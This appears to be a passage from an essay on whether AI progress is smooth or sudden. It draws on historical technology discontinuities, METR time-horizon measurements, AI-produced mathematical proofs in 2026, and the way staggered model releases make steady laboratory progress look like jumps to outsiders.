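A more systematic approach is to count jumps across many technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large.

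Of 38 trends examined in 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had a large one. Many of these trends were too short or uneven for anyone to be sure what the next point should have been. Only 12 trends had a large jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events account for those jumps, including the first pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

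Because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, 12 in 38 is a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies, not an estimate for AI. The study does show that large jumps happen, so technology does not always advance gradually. But even among trends selected this way, most had no large, clear jump.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how several sudden jumps in technology happened. Aircraft grew faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. When aircraft gained enough range in 1919, their years of gains in speed raised the record about fourfold at once. Anyone who had followed progress in aircraft instead of crossing times could have seen the jump coming, and Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles.

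A jump can also be very narrow. For a 140-character message, the 1858 telegraph cable improved on the speed of ships by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable transmitted so slowly that a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

One of the ten events involves a finite-time singularity. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The size of the break therefore depends on which curve an observer fits. Ship sizes, like population, left the hyperbola before it reached infinity. The *Great Eastern*'s owners never filled its holds, and by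 many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect further rapid progress.

The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. This is limited reassurance, because the study measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and a fast trend makes even a huge jump look small. In a trend that doubles every four months, a model that suddenly did a hundred times better than the last one would be only about two years ahead of schedule. It would have to do a billion times better to count as a ten-year discontinuity. The measure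 works well for pyramids and bridges, but a fast exponential trend could move too quickly for any institution to keep up and still never count as discontinuous.

### Whether AI progress has been smooth

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly programming, and METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the model behind the first ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

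The time horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period and 131 days since 2023. Over the 18 months before a rule takes effect, the time horizon would grow sevenfold at the 196-day rate and 18-fold at the 131-day rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates the most recent growth at tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once one new training method takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

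Even forecasters who follow this trend closely have been surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier guess that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, which was already above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February.

But Lee notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. If the true figure was 5 hours, the doubling after GPT-5 took about eight months, slower than the long-run average. If it was 66, each doubling took less than six weeks. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could not tell how much further its ability went. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, at the upper edge of what METR could measure. In early October, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that METR's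 page had recorded no update since 8 May. The best-known record of AI progress therefore could not show clearly whether progress had sped up, at the time when people most wanted to know.

Tests of this kind also favour tidy tasks with clear answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on the messy work inside those companies. He writes that between June and October 2026, the length of real OpenAI research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Ability at real work may therefore be rising more gradually than the charts suggest. His figures cover only a few months, and are no better a basis for a long forecast than the ones he criticises.

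Mathematics, by contrast, seems to be advancing in one jump after another. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, efficient algorithms can't find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Scott Aaronson described the release in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) and reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

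A proof fails if any step is wrong, so modest, steady improvements in a model's reliability at each step can look like an abrupt jump in its ability to prove things. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than one proof in a hundred. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

Another October result, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built many other results. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The new method for one of the two problems takes time proportional to n^1.9992 instead of n^2, where n is the size of the input. For a million items, that saves only about 1% of the time, but an assumption that many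 people had relied on went from plausible to false.

The results of 2026 look more like a rapid series of advances than a single leap. OpenAI's model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in May, another solved ten open problems in August, and the larger results followed in October and November. Several famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open in late November. Without a reliable scale for the difficulty of unsolved problems, nobody can say whether progress was exponential or faster. Still, these advances took only six months, less time than many mathematics journals need to review a paper.

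### Steady inside, sudden outside

Progress on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one scale, can look very different from outside a laboratory. Zvi notes that a plot of only Anthropic's public models could show a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. When METR added unreleased Anthropic models, the step became a steeper slope. Infobae reports that this also raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published to 1.9 times. METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

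Outsiders see a jump whenever a laboratory improves its models continuously but releases them only occasionally. If ability doubles every four months and a company releases one model a year, the public sees an eightfold increase each time, while the staff see steady progress. Something like this happened with AlphaGo. It beat a professional player in private in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until the following January. The engineers had watched it improve week by week, while most Go players had thought such a program was about ten years away.

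Both sides of the takeoff debate could be describing the same events correctly, since people developing the technology would see steady progress where outsiders would see a sudden change. The outsiders' view usually matters more for judging how much time there is to respond, because legislators, courts and rival governments are outsiders, and most of them start to react only when they learn that the technology exists.

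Secrecy can therefore turn a soft takeoff in the laboratory into a hard one for the public. Caution can do this unintentionally. If a company holds back a model for six months of safety work while its research continues at the same pace, the increase people see at its next release grows by another factor of almost three. Officials would lose less time if companies told them about dangerous abilities before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they told the US government about weaknesses in current cryptography before announcing them publicly.
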